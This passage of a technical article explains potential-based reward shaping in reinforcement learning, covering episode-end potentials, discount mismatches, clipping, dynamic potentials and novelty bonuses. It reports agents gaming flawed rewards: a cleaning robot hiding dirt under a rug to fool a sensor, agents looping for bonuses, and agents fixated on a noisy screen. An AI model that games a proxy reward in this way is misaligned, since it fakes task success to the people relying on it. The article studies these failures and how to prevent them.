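A base reward of −F/2 always turns this difference into a mistake. Adding F gives a shaped reward of F/2, which ranks policies by how much bonus they collect. The base reward ranks them in the opposite order, so the best policy under the shaped reward is the worst one for the task. With the corridor's original bonus, each forward step would have a base reward of −1/2 and a shaped reward of +1/2. The course notes *Inverse RL* state the result in this strong form: no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the base reward.

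The theorem proves only that such a task exists, and it may be one that nobody would set. The corridor's original bonus is not a change in potential, yet finishing was still the best policy at γ = 0.9. A bonus of another form can therefore be harmless in the designer's own task, but the designer has to show that it is, for example with the loop test.

A quick way to check a bonus is to set the base reward to zero. Jenner and colleagues prove that a bonus is safe for every base reward if and only if all policies are equally good under the bonus alone. If an agent trained only on the bonus can improve its return, the bonus favours some policies over others and is not safe for every base reward.

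The 1999 proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more, for instance that a robot in a grid can't jump across the room, even if they are unsure where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make other forms of bonus safe. Potential-based shaping remains the only safe form as long as, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each one. Ordinary grid worlds meet this condition.

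A designer who knows the environment completely has more freedom. *Inverse RL* notes that further changes to the reward may be safe once the environment and base reward are fixed, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change that preserves the best policies in a given task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always safe, but it gives the agent no guidance.

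The theorem also holds when several agents learn together. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give each player its own potential and prove both halves of the theorem for Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But many games have more than one equilibrium, some better for the players than others, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will learn.

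### What the theorem does not promise

Policy invariance doesn't prevent slow learning. In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) note that agents with different potentials approach the same optimum but behave differently while learning. With one deliberately flawed potential, their agent performed worse after 100 episodes than it did without shaping.

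Potential-based shaping also cannot correct a flawed base reward like the racing boat's. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides a small demonstration. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, up to a maximum of 24. The true objective is the number of pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

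Osei first compared two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts, with 40 steps per episode. The exploiter covered every piece of dirt it reached, while the honest policy carried each one to the bin. They scored 24.0 and 23.9 on the proxy, but 0 and 3.6 on the true objective.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on changes in the sensor count plus potential-based shaping. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying dirt, minus the distance to the bin and then on to the next piece. This potential described actual cleaning quite well, but after 500 episodes the robot's final policy covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. It scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective.

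The fault lay in the sensor's reward, not the shaping. Covering a piece of dirt raises the sensor count as much as picking it up does, and the robot can then go straight to the next piece. A robot that picks up the dirt has to visit the bin first, and with a discount factor of 0.95 that delay greatly reduces its return. Covering dirt therefore earns the highest return under the sensor's reward, and it remains the best policy when the shaping bonus is one that preserves the best policy.

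To correct this, Osei changed the reward itself. The second agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 more if it was still carrying a piece when the episode ended. Its final policy never used the rug. It again scored 23 on the proxy, but its true score rose to 2 out of 4.

Osei explains that these penalties fit the task so well because every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on board the robot at the end. The rise in the sensor count therefore equals deliveries plus penalised events. After subtracting 2 for each penalised event, and leaving aside shaping and discounting, the total reward is deliveries minus penalised events. The penalties thus brought the proxy close to the true objective without measuring that objective. This was possible because the grid world has exactly two ways to raise the sensor count without a delivery,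 and the designer knew both. Osei cautions that the equation may fail where one action can affect several pieces at once.

The improvement can't be credited to the penalties alone, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true score fell back towards the first agent's, so the demonstrations were probably essential, at least for this learning method.

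Some of the reported figures also conflict. Osei describes the second agent as free of both exploits, but the accounting lists one penalised event in its final run. The agent covered nothing, so it must have been carrying a piece of dirt when time ran out. The first agent's sensor count of 23 means that three dirty cells had changed, but the accounting lists only two.

Both agents trained and ran on a single fixed layout, so the scores of 0 and 2 don't show how often either result would occur on other layouts. The comparison of hand-coded policies is stronger evidence because it covers 20 layouts. It shows that the sensor's reward is nearly the same for honest cleaning and concealment, and no choice of potential could have corrected that.

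## Keeping the guarantee in a real implementation

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because its terms cancel, and they have to cancel in the rewards the learner actually receives. A program can use the right formula and still break the cancellation by mishandling the end of an episode, using the wrong discount factor, or clipping or rescaling rewards. These mistakes produce no error message, but the agent learns a slightly different task.

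### Potential left over at the end of an episode

Suppose an agent stands in a room with potential 0 and two exits, each one step away. Exit A has a reward of 10 and a potential of 0. Exit B has a reward of 5, but the designer misjudged it and gave it a potential of 8. At γ = 0.99, leaving by A earns 10 and leaving by B earns 5 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92, so the agent learns to leave by B.

In the middle of an episode the agent would give the 7.92 back on its next step, when the formula subtracts the potential of the state it is leaving. After an exit there is no next step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the total for an episode of n steps:

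shaped return = base return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions decide where it ends, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can bias it towards one ending. In Grześ's example, one exit has no reward and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the agent prefer the exit with no reward at any γ above about 0.10.

The fix is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode ends. Both exits then earn no shaping reward, and A is the better exit, 10 to 5. The state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists zero potential at the end of the episode as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite.

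Setting the final shaping reward to zero, instead of the final potential, only moves the problem back one step, as Grześ showed after proposing the method in a 2010 thesis. If a hallway with potential 8 leads to exit B, the agent collects 7.92 on entering the hallway and keeps it. With a final potential of zero, the step out of the hallway gives a shaping reward of −8, which after discounting cancels the 7.92 exactly.

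Giving every ending the same nonzero potential doesn't work in general either. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that the guarantee holds exactly when the leftover term does not depend on the agent's actions. A shared potential of 10 meets this condition if all episodes have the same length, or if γ = 1 and every policy reaches an ending. Otherwise the agent can change the term by finishing sooner. At γ = 0.99, the term is 9.90 if the episode ends after one step and 8.18 if it ends after twenty, which gives a quick failure an advantage of 1.72 over a slow success.

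The correct rule can look like a bug. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that falls into a pit 15 cells from the goal receives a shaping reward of +15. But an agent that starts 15 cells away collects the same discounted total by walking to the goal, so falling gives it no advantage. A designer who wants to punish falling should do so in the base reward.

The usual symptom of a leftover potential is that episodes increasingly end in one particular way while the shaped return rises and the base return falls. If the leftover potentials are negative, the agent instead puts off ending the episode.

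### True endings and time limits

Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for this, which require different code.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length. Running out of time is then a true ending, so no later rewards count. The agent needs the remaining time as one of its inputs, because a state ten steps from the goal is worth much less with five steps left than with fifty.

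In other tasks the time limit exists only so that training can restart often and from varied places. The agent should then learn as if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues do this by bootstrapping, or using the agent's own value estimate in place of rewards it hasn't yet seen. The target for the value estimate is r at a true ending, but r + γV(s′) at a training cut-off, as at any other step.

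"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares ways of handling a time limit in a small grid world with one exit worth 50 and another worth 20, a cost of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. An ordinary agent always headed for the nearest exit, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that saw the remaining time stayed still in those cases, which is the best policy if the time limit is part of the task. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off headed for the most rewarding exit, which is the best policy if the limit is only used in training. In another test, a simulated hopping robot trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

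The sources give conflicting advice about the potential at a time limit. Grześ sets it to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, repeat this. That is right for a learner that counts nothing after the last step, but wrong for one that bootstraps there. A bootstrapping learner's estimate belongs to the shaped task, so it should approach V(s′) − Φ(s′), and the full target is

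r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r − Φ(s) + γV(s′)

The potential of s′ correctly cancels. If the code sets Φ(s′) to zero in the shaping reward but still bootstraps, the target is too low by γΦ(s′). With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 8, the error is 7.92 at every time-out, and promising states look worse the more often episodes stop in them. The code must therefore set both the final value and the final potential to zero, or neither.

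| Why the episode stopped | Value after the last state | Potential of the last state |
|---|---|---|
| True ending | 0 | 0 |
| Time limit that belongs to the task | 0, with remaining time as an input | 0 |
| Time limit used only for training | The learner's estimate | Its usual value |

Software often doesn't distinguish time-outs from true endings. Pardo and colleagues found that the standard control tasks in OpenAI's Gym toolkit reported time-outs as true endings by default, so they had to remove the code that enforced the limit and change their learning algorithm to match. The shaping code in imitation, a Python library for learning rewards and imitating experts, takes a single flag for the end of an episode. Anyone using such code has to check whether a time-out also sets the flag.

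### A discount factor that doesn't match

Programmers often write the shaping reward as a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is correct when γ = 1. When the learner discounts, the plain difference equals the correct shaping reward plus an extra term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra term gives the agent a bonus at every step for being in a state with a high potential. At γ = 0.99, each bonus is only 1% of the potential, but an agent that stays in one state forever collects the full potential in discounted reward.

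For example, a cell one step from a goal worth 5 might have a potential of 8. The goal ends the episode, so its potential is zero, and finishing earns 5 − 8 = −3. Under the correct formula, waiting forever earns −0.08 per step, a discounted total of −8, so finishing is better by 5, as in the base task. Under the plain difference, waiting earns 0, which is better than −3, so the agent waits next to the goal forever.

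The sign of the potential matters. The corridor repair that subtracted 1 for each step away from the goal used the plain difference in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, and it removed the loop. When potentials are negative, the extra term is a small penalty for being far from the goal, which usually pushes the agent the right way. But like any step penalty, it can also make a quick failure score higher than a long walk to the goal. BEHAVIOR's *potential_reward*, a reward function for simulated robots, is of this kind. Its documentation describes a reward proportional to the difference in potential between steps, gives distance to the goal as a common potential, and lists no parameter for the discount factor.

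The shaping term needs the same discount factor as the learner. The basic shaping class in imitation has its own discount factor, which defaults to 0.99. If the learner uses 0.997, as the *Pokémon Red* agent did, waiting in a state with potential 8 still incurs a penalty of 0.08 per step, but the learner discounts later steps less, so the total penalty is 26.7 instead of 8. The extra 18.7 wrongly discourages the agent from entering promising states. Having both parts of the program read γ from the same variable prevents this.

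### Clipping and normalisation

Clipping replaces rewards outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. A designer may be tempted to clip negative shaping rewards to zero because some of them look wrong. For example, Müller and Kudenko point out that when potentials are positive, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to 100.5 earns −0.505.

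But the negative rewards stop the agent from profiting by going back and forth. In the corridor with potentials of minus the distance, stepping back from the cell next to the goal earns −0.98 and returning earns 1.01. If the code raises the −0.98 to zero, each lap earns 0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 1.00, and looping forever is worth 50.25, while finishing is worth 11. The altered reward is almost the same as the original bonus for forward steps, whose loop was worth 49.75.

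Limiting rewards in both directions can also create a loop if the potential rises gradually and falls suddenly. An agent might climb eight ledges that each raise the potential by 1, then drop to the bottom in a single step. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the agent gains about 8 on the climb and loses only 1 in the fall. A designer can instead shrink the shaping rewards by multiplying the whole potential by a number such as 0.1, since the result is still a potential.

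Normalisation rescales rewards to a standard range, often by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is safe, but subtracting an average shifts every reward by a constant. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. But an episode's final state needs a potential of zero. At γ = 0.99, subtracting an average of 0.5 gives every state, including the final one, a potential of 50. This is the same as the step cost of 0.5 that made the agent in the corridor jump into the pit.

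Most normalisers estimate the standard deviation as training proceeds. Until the estimate settles, they may scale the reward for a step up in potential differently from the penalty for the step back down. Normalising the base and shaping rewards separately adds another risk, because subtracting an average from the shaping reward creates the same false potential at the ends of episodes. The imitation library's shaping code accepts only a raw reward network and raises an error if the network is already normalised. Shaping before normalising keeps the two rewards in proportion, but it doesn't make subtracting an average safe.

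### Advice about actions

A potential on states can't directly express a hint such as "turn left here". In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action, in two forms. Look-ahead advice uses the agent's next action a′:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, here s₋ and a₋:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

The terms cancel in both forms, but they leave different remainders. With look-ahead advice, the remainder is the potential of the action the agent is about to choose:

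Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

This can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 5, and the designer correctly favours the first with a potential of 3, against 0 for the second. Their shaped values are 4 and 5, so an agent that picks the highest value takes the worse action. Good advice has made the recommended action look bad. The agent has to add the potential back whenever it chooses, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out:

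best action = the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

In Q-learning, the same correction has to go into the update, where the learner assumes the best next action. Policy invariance also requires removing the action potentials from the final Q-values after training, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). An agent that learns to do the opposite of what the designer advised is a sign that the correction is missing.

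Look-back advice leaves the term −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, which depends only on what the agent has already done. This term lowers the value of every available action equally, so the agent can choose by its Q-values without correcting them. But the reward now depends on the previous step, which a table of Q-values doesn't record. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, which makes the estimates noisier.

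In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to avoid these restrictions with a method for converting any ordinary reward function into an action potential that changes over time. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues later disproved the method's guarantee. The first action of an episode is still the best one, but later actions may not be.

### Average rewards and several agents

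When a task never ends and the goal is to maximize average reward per step, the correct shaping term is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps it adds up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so if Φ is bounded, its average per step shrinks to zero as n grows. Keeping γ in the shaping term would be a mistake here. With γ = 0.99, an agent waiting at a potential of 8 would lose 0.08 per step for as long as it ran.

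*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) proved the first result of this kind. It uses action potentials, so its agents also have to add the potential back when choosing actions. Given imperfect advice, the shaped agent still learned the best policy, and did so faster than an agent without advice. An agent that used the advice to rule out actions never learned the best policy.

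The guarantee that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged in games with several agents also depends on final potentials of zero. Grześ shows this with a two-step game for two players. The first player's opening move leads either to a sure reward of 9 or to a second round, where the players receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The original game has equilibria that end in 10 and in 9. A large enough potential on the final state worth −10 creates a new equilibrium in which play ends there. Setting the final potentials to zero removes this equilibrium, but shaping that favours the safe branch may still lead the players to settle for 9.

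### Checking an implementation

Designers can use Grześ's equation for the shaped return to test an implementation numerically without a trained agent, by checking that the shaping rewards in any episode add up to the predicted amount.

1. Run some episodes with random actions. Include every way an episode can stop and some episodes in which the agent backtracks.
2. At each step, record the state and the added reward, which is the reward that enters the learner's update minus the base reward. Measure it after any clipping or normalisation, and undo any fixed rescaling first.
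3. Add up the added rewards, discounted with the γ in the learner's own settings.
4. Compare the sum with −Φ(s₀) if the learner treats the stop as an ending, or with γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) if it bootstraps there. Only rounding error should remain.

For example, suppose an agent in the corridor starts next to the goal, steps back, steps forward and finishes. The discounted shaping rewards should sum to 1. Correct code gives −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.99² × 1 = 1.00. Code that clips negative shaping rewards gives 1.98, and code that uses the plain difference in potential gives 0.97.

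The way the error varies between episodes helps to identify the fault.

| Fault | Sum minus prediction |
|---|---|
| Potential left over at a true ending | γⁿΦ(sₙ), so it depends on where the episode ended |
| Plain difference with a discounting learner | 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the potentials entered |
| Negative shaping rewards clipped to zero | Never negative, and larger after more backtracking |
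| Constant c added to every reward | c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so it depends only on the episode's length |

The first fault can go unnoticed in episodes that reach the goal. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is zero there, so the leftover term appears only when an episode ends somewhere else. The test therefore has to include episodes that fail to reach the goal.

The test checks only rewards, so the target the learner uses at a time-out needs a separate check, and it should match the table of endings above. With look-ahead advice, the code that chooses actions also needs checking, because the sum at a true ending will match the predicted −Φ(s₀, a₀) whether or not the agent adds the potential back.

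As a final test, the designer can train the complete system in the room with two exits, once with shaping and once without. The agent should leave by exit A both times. The numerical test is worth repeating after any change to γ, the normaliser or the conditions that end an episode.

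## Guidance that changes during training

A hand-written potential usually stays fixed while the agent learns, but a learned heuristic changes as a reward model receives new ratings, a value estimate improves, or novel states become familiar. The bonus for the same move can therefore differ from one visit to the next, so a loop whose bonuses used to total zero may start to give a net reward.

Suppose an agent can move between two rooms, and the potential is a novelty estimate. The agent's current room has a potential of 0, and the other room's potential recovers to 1 while the agent is away. With γ = 0.99, if the potentials were frozen at any moment, going to the other room and back would earn a discounted total bonus of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. But the potentials change after every move. If the code calculates each bonus from the latest potentials, every move takes the agent from a potential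 of 0 to a potential of 1 and earns 0.99. Going back and forth forever then earns a discounted total of 99.

### Evaluating each potential at its own time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing potential can keep the guarantee of policy invariance. The shaping reward has to use each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

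Here t is the time the agent arrived at s, and t′ is the time it arrived at s′. The code stores the potential it used when the agent arrived at a state and subtracts that same number on the next step, even if the state's potential has changed since.

In the two rooms, the first move still earns 0.99. On every later move, the agent gains 0.99 for the room it enters and loses the potential of 1 that the old room had when the agent entered it, a net loss of 0.01. After discounting, these losses add up to 0.99 and cancel the first gain, so the total shaping reward from the loop is zero. As with a fixed potential, the total is −Φ(s₀, t₀) whatever the agent does, and the shaping reward for every action available at time t includes the same subtraction of Φ(s, t).

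Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential need not converge before the agent does, contrary to what some researchers had argued. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never converged. They also proved that no set of starting values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, although starting values can reproduce that of a fixed one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on their theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training.

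The theorem describes the shaped task, not how well an agent learns it. A table of Q-values holds one number for each action in a state, but the correct number, Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t), changes with the potential. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 5. If the agent last tried the first when the potential was 3, and the second after the potential had fallen to 0, the table holds 4 and 5. The agent then prefers the second action, which is worse, until it tries the first again.

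Many methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the agent learns repeatedly. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee fails if the code updates a stored step's arrival potential but not its departure potential. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary potential-based shaping, though the shaped task then changes whenever the potential does.

Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming policy invariance for a potential that depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored experience. The argument then covers only a much larger problem, whose states include the contents of the learner, and its results don't carry over to the original task. The potential must still be zero at the end of an episode.

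### Turning any advice into a potential

An expert often finds it easier to reward good actions than to rate states. In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such advice, written as a reward A(s, a), into a potential. The agent learns the potential as a second value function, with the sign of the advice reversed:

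Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is the learning rate. Once Φ has settled, the term in brackets averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) averages A(s, a). The agent therefore receives the expert's advice, on average, as a change in potential.

A test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. When the advice was added directly to the reward, the agent discovered a loop and got worse over 100 episodes. With the converted advice, it learned faster than an agent with no advice.

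An agent normally has to add an action potential back when it chooses an action, even if Φ started at zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that a zero start made this step unnecessary, because only the starting potential survives the cancellation. Behboudian and colleagues corrected this in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. For a choice at time t, the cancellation starts at that choice and leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the current potential of the chosen action, which is no longer zero.

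Because of this flaw, the conversion ends up having the same effect as adding the advice directly to the reward. For a fixed policy, Φ settles at minus the discounted total of the advice still to come, so subtracting Φ raises each action's value by that total. If two actions are worth 7 and 5, and bad advice adds a total of 3 after the second and nothing after the first, their shaped values are 7 and 8, and the worse action ranks higher. Harutyunyan and colleagues missed this because they hadn't tested whether advice could change the final policy. The two methods are equivalent only after Φ has settled, which may be why their grid agent didn't loop within 100 episodes.

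The direct fix is to add the current potential Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action. This restores the correct ranking, 7 to 5, but in Behboudian and colleagues' experiments good advice then no longer sped up learning, as expected, since the correction removes the advice from the choice. They instead recommended policy invariant explicit shaping, which biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. Agents using it learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy with misleading advice. Forbes and colleagues object that the method is safe only because it removes the guidance for part of training, so the designer has to decide how long to keep the guidance.

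### Novelty bonuses and the unpredictable screen

Novelty bonuses are meant to change during training. They reward the agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly, which helps when the base reward is too rare to guide exploration. The simplest kind counts visits and gives a bonus of, for example, 1 for the first visit to a state, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Counting exact states works poorly when the agent sees camera images, because almost every image is new.

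Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus, from 2017, uses prediction errors instead. One network reduces each state to the features that the agent's actions can influence. A second network predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action. The bonus is proportional to the squared error:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The number η sets the size of the bonus. The predictor keeps training on what the agent sees, so its errors on familiar moves shrink, and so does the bonus for those moves. Most loops therefore stop producing a bonus after a few laps.

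An agent can keep collecting a prediction-error bonus by repeating the same behavior if the error can't shrink. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by placing a screen that showed random images in a simulated maze. The predictor can't learn to guess the next image, so the agent can collect the bonus for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The animated flowers that kept Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent in the starting town are an unplanned example.

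Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, reduced the problem to a row of eight states, with the agent starting at one end and the only real reward at the other. In the second and third states, an action called "watch TV" moves the agent to one of those two states at random. Their predictor always predicts the next state it has seen most often. It gets every other move right after one observation, but keeps getting the result of watching TV wrong half the time. The bonus for watching TV averages η/4 per step. With η at 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost none of the real reward.

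Random network distillation, another method from 2018, avoids the simplest form of the problem. It trains a predictor to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current state, and uses the error as the bonus. The predictor doesn't have to predict the next state, so its error soon falls on a screen that flips between a few images. A screen with endless new images could still keep the agent watching. Rewarding accurate predictions instead of errors causes the opposite failure, where the agent stares at a blank wall.

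### Turning the bonus down

The usual remedy is to multiply the bonus by a coefficient and reduce the coefficient until the bad behaviour stops. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests three coefficients for random network distillation in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

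| Novelty coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the small grid, the agent solved the task with a coefficient of 0.01 but usually failed with 0.1. The best coefficient only matched training without a bonus. On the larger grid, where the agent needed help, none of the three values helped, though a finer search might have found one that did.

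Tuning is therefore a weak safeguard. It works only if the designer can measure success on the base reward, and it gives little indication of what to try next when every setting fails. A coefficient that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another, or for the same task with γ closer to 1.

### Paying the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bonus but cancels it at the end of the episode. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the agent its usual bonuses until the last step. It then replaces the last bonus with a penalty equal to the sum of all the earlier ones, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it.

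For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of its first two steps, then finishes on the third. The amount subtracted at the end is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.35. Discounted back to the start, this is worth 1.9, the same as the two bonuses, so an agent that spends an episode watching a random screen gains nothing from it overall.

This is a form of potential-based shaping, because any sequence of bonuses is already a sequence of changes in potential. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

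Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

which has the required form if Φₜ = −Uₜ. The code never has to calculate this potential, because it already has the bonuses. Without the final charge, however, the agent could raise its return by choosing actions with a large U. With the charge, all that remains at step t is the debt for bonuses from earlier steps, which the agent can no longer change.

The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts and prediction errors satisfy this assumption, but empowerment generally doesn't. Empowerment is a bonus for being in states where the agent's actions strongly influence what follows.

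Applying the penalty at the end of the episode also keeps the bonuses useful as hints, because the agent follows them at first and only later learns that they don't affect its return. But a large final penalty can teach the agent that whatever it reaches late in an episode is bad, which discourages exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore added a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final penalty averages zero.

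They tested both versions in DoorKey-8×8 with a visit-count bonus of size α. Each cell in the table gives the training steps needed, in millions, followed by the average episode length after training. A shorter episode means a more direct route to the goal.

| Training | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | Not learned | Not learned |
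| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Repaid bonus | 2.29; 37.1 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Normalised and repaid bonus | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

In the two settings with larger bonuses, the normalised version learned fastest and found shorter routes than the ordinary bonus, which has no guarantee but still led the agent to the goal. The unnormalised version failed in both settings, even though it has the same guarantee as the normalised version. In a second test, where an agent had to walk along a cliff, random network distillation and the unnormalised version both failed to reach the goal. The normalised version did as well as training without a bonus.

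These results don't show that repayment would have let Wang and colleagues' agents succeed on the larger grid. Forbes and colleagues used a different bonus, based on the agent's exact position and whether it held the key, and gave their agent a memory. Their agent solved the task even with the ordinary bonus.

Forbes and colleagues' Generalized Reward Matching can subtract each bonus in parts, as long as it subtracts the full amount by the end of the episode. In their tests, some schedules worked better than either a single subtraction at the end or the ordinary bonus.

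Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, that does not need episodes or later deductions to offset the bonuses. The learner estimates the values of the base reward and the bonus separately. It then adjusts any bonus that would make an action with a lower base value look as good as the best one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while the earlier conversions did no better than training without a bonus. The adjustments depend on the learner's value estimates, and the guarantee assumes that training ends with a stable policy.

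### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues consider a final charge inappropriate when a bonus stands for knowledge, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. They instead treat the agent's entire experience as part of its state. The resulting model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A potential can then depend on the whole history h:

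F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

A bonus that seems to change during training becomes a fixed function once the state is enlarged to include the agent's experience. The value of each enlarged state is the sum of two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its current position with only its initial knowledge, and the value of information is how much its experience has added to that. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, but watching a random screen has none, even though it produces high prediction error.

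Lidayan and colleagues study meta-learning, in which an outer system trains a learning algorithm over many tasks. They prove that a bonus is certain to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it is a change in a potential that depends on the history. They tested this on a game with ten pulls and two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The bonus was based on the number of pulls of whichever lever paid out first. When this count was used as a potential, the system found a good strategy sooner. When it was given directly as a reward, the system learned to stick with the first winning lever even when it was the worse one.

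For ordinary training, they prove a weaker result, which holds if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. Only the potential at the end of an episode can favour one policy over another. Such a potential eventually has less than any chosen amount ε left to rise, and from then on the best policy under the shaped reward is at most ε worse than the best policy under the base reward. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, so when an episode ends early, the code has to give the remaining shaping rewards on the last step.

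A prediction error can't serve as this kind of potential because it rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues split curiosity into two parts for their row of eight states. The first is an ordinary potential on states, based on the errors of a fixed model, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states but not for staying in them. The second is a potential that records the best accuracy the learning predictor has reached on a fixed set of moves, which the screen can't keep raising. The agent found the real reward sooner than it did without a bonus and didn't get stuck at the screen. In a longer project, the designer could refresh the fixed model and the set of moves between episodes, but not during one.

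Lidayan and colleagues also tried a harder control task, Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to back up one slope to build enough speed to climb the other. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until the car reaches the goal. When the agent was also rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because it was penalized every time the car rolled back down the slope. They then used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With this potential, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without shaping.

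## Choosing a potential that does not slow learning or trap the agent

Policy invariance means that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not ensure that an agent finds one quickly. Because every training run is finite, a designer also needs a potential that helps the agent learn. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) requires that shaping preserve the best policies and that, from some point in training onwards, the agent earn at least as much base reward as it would have without shaping. Potential-based shaping guarantees only the first of these requirements.

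### The potential as a first guess

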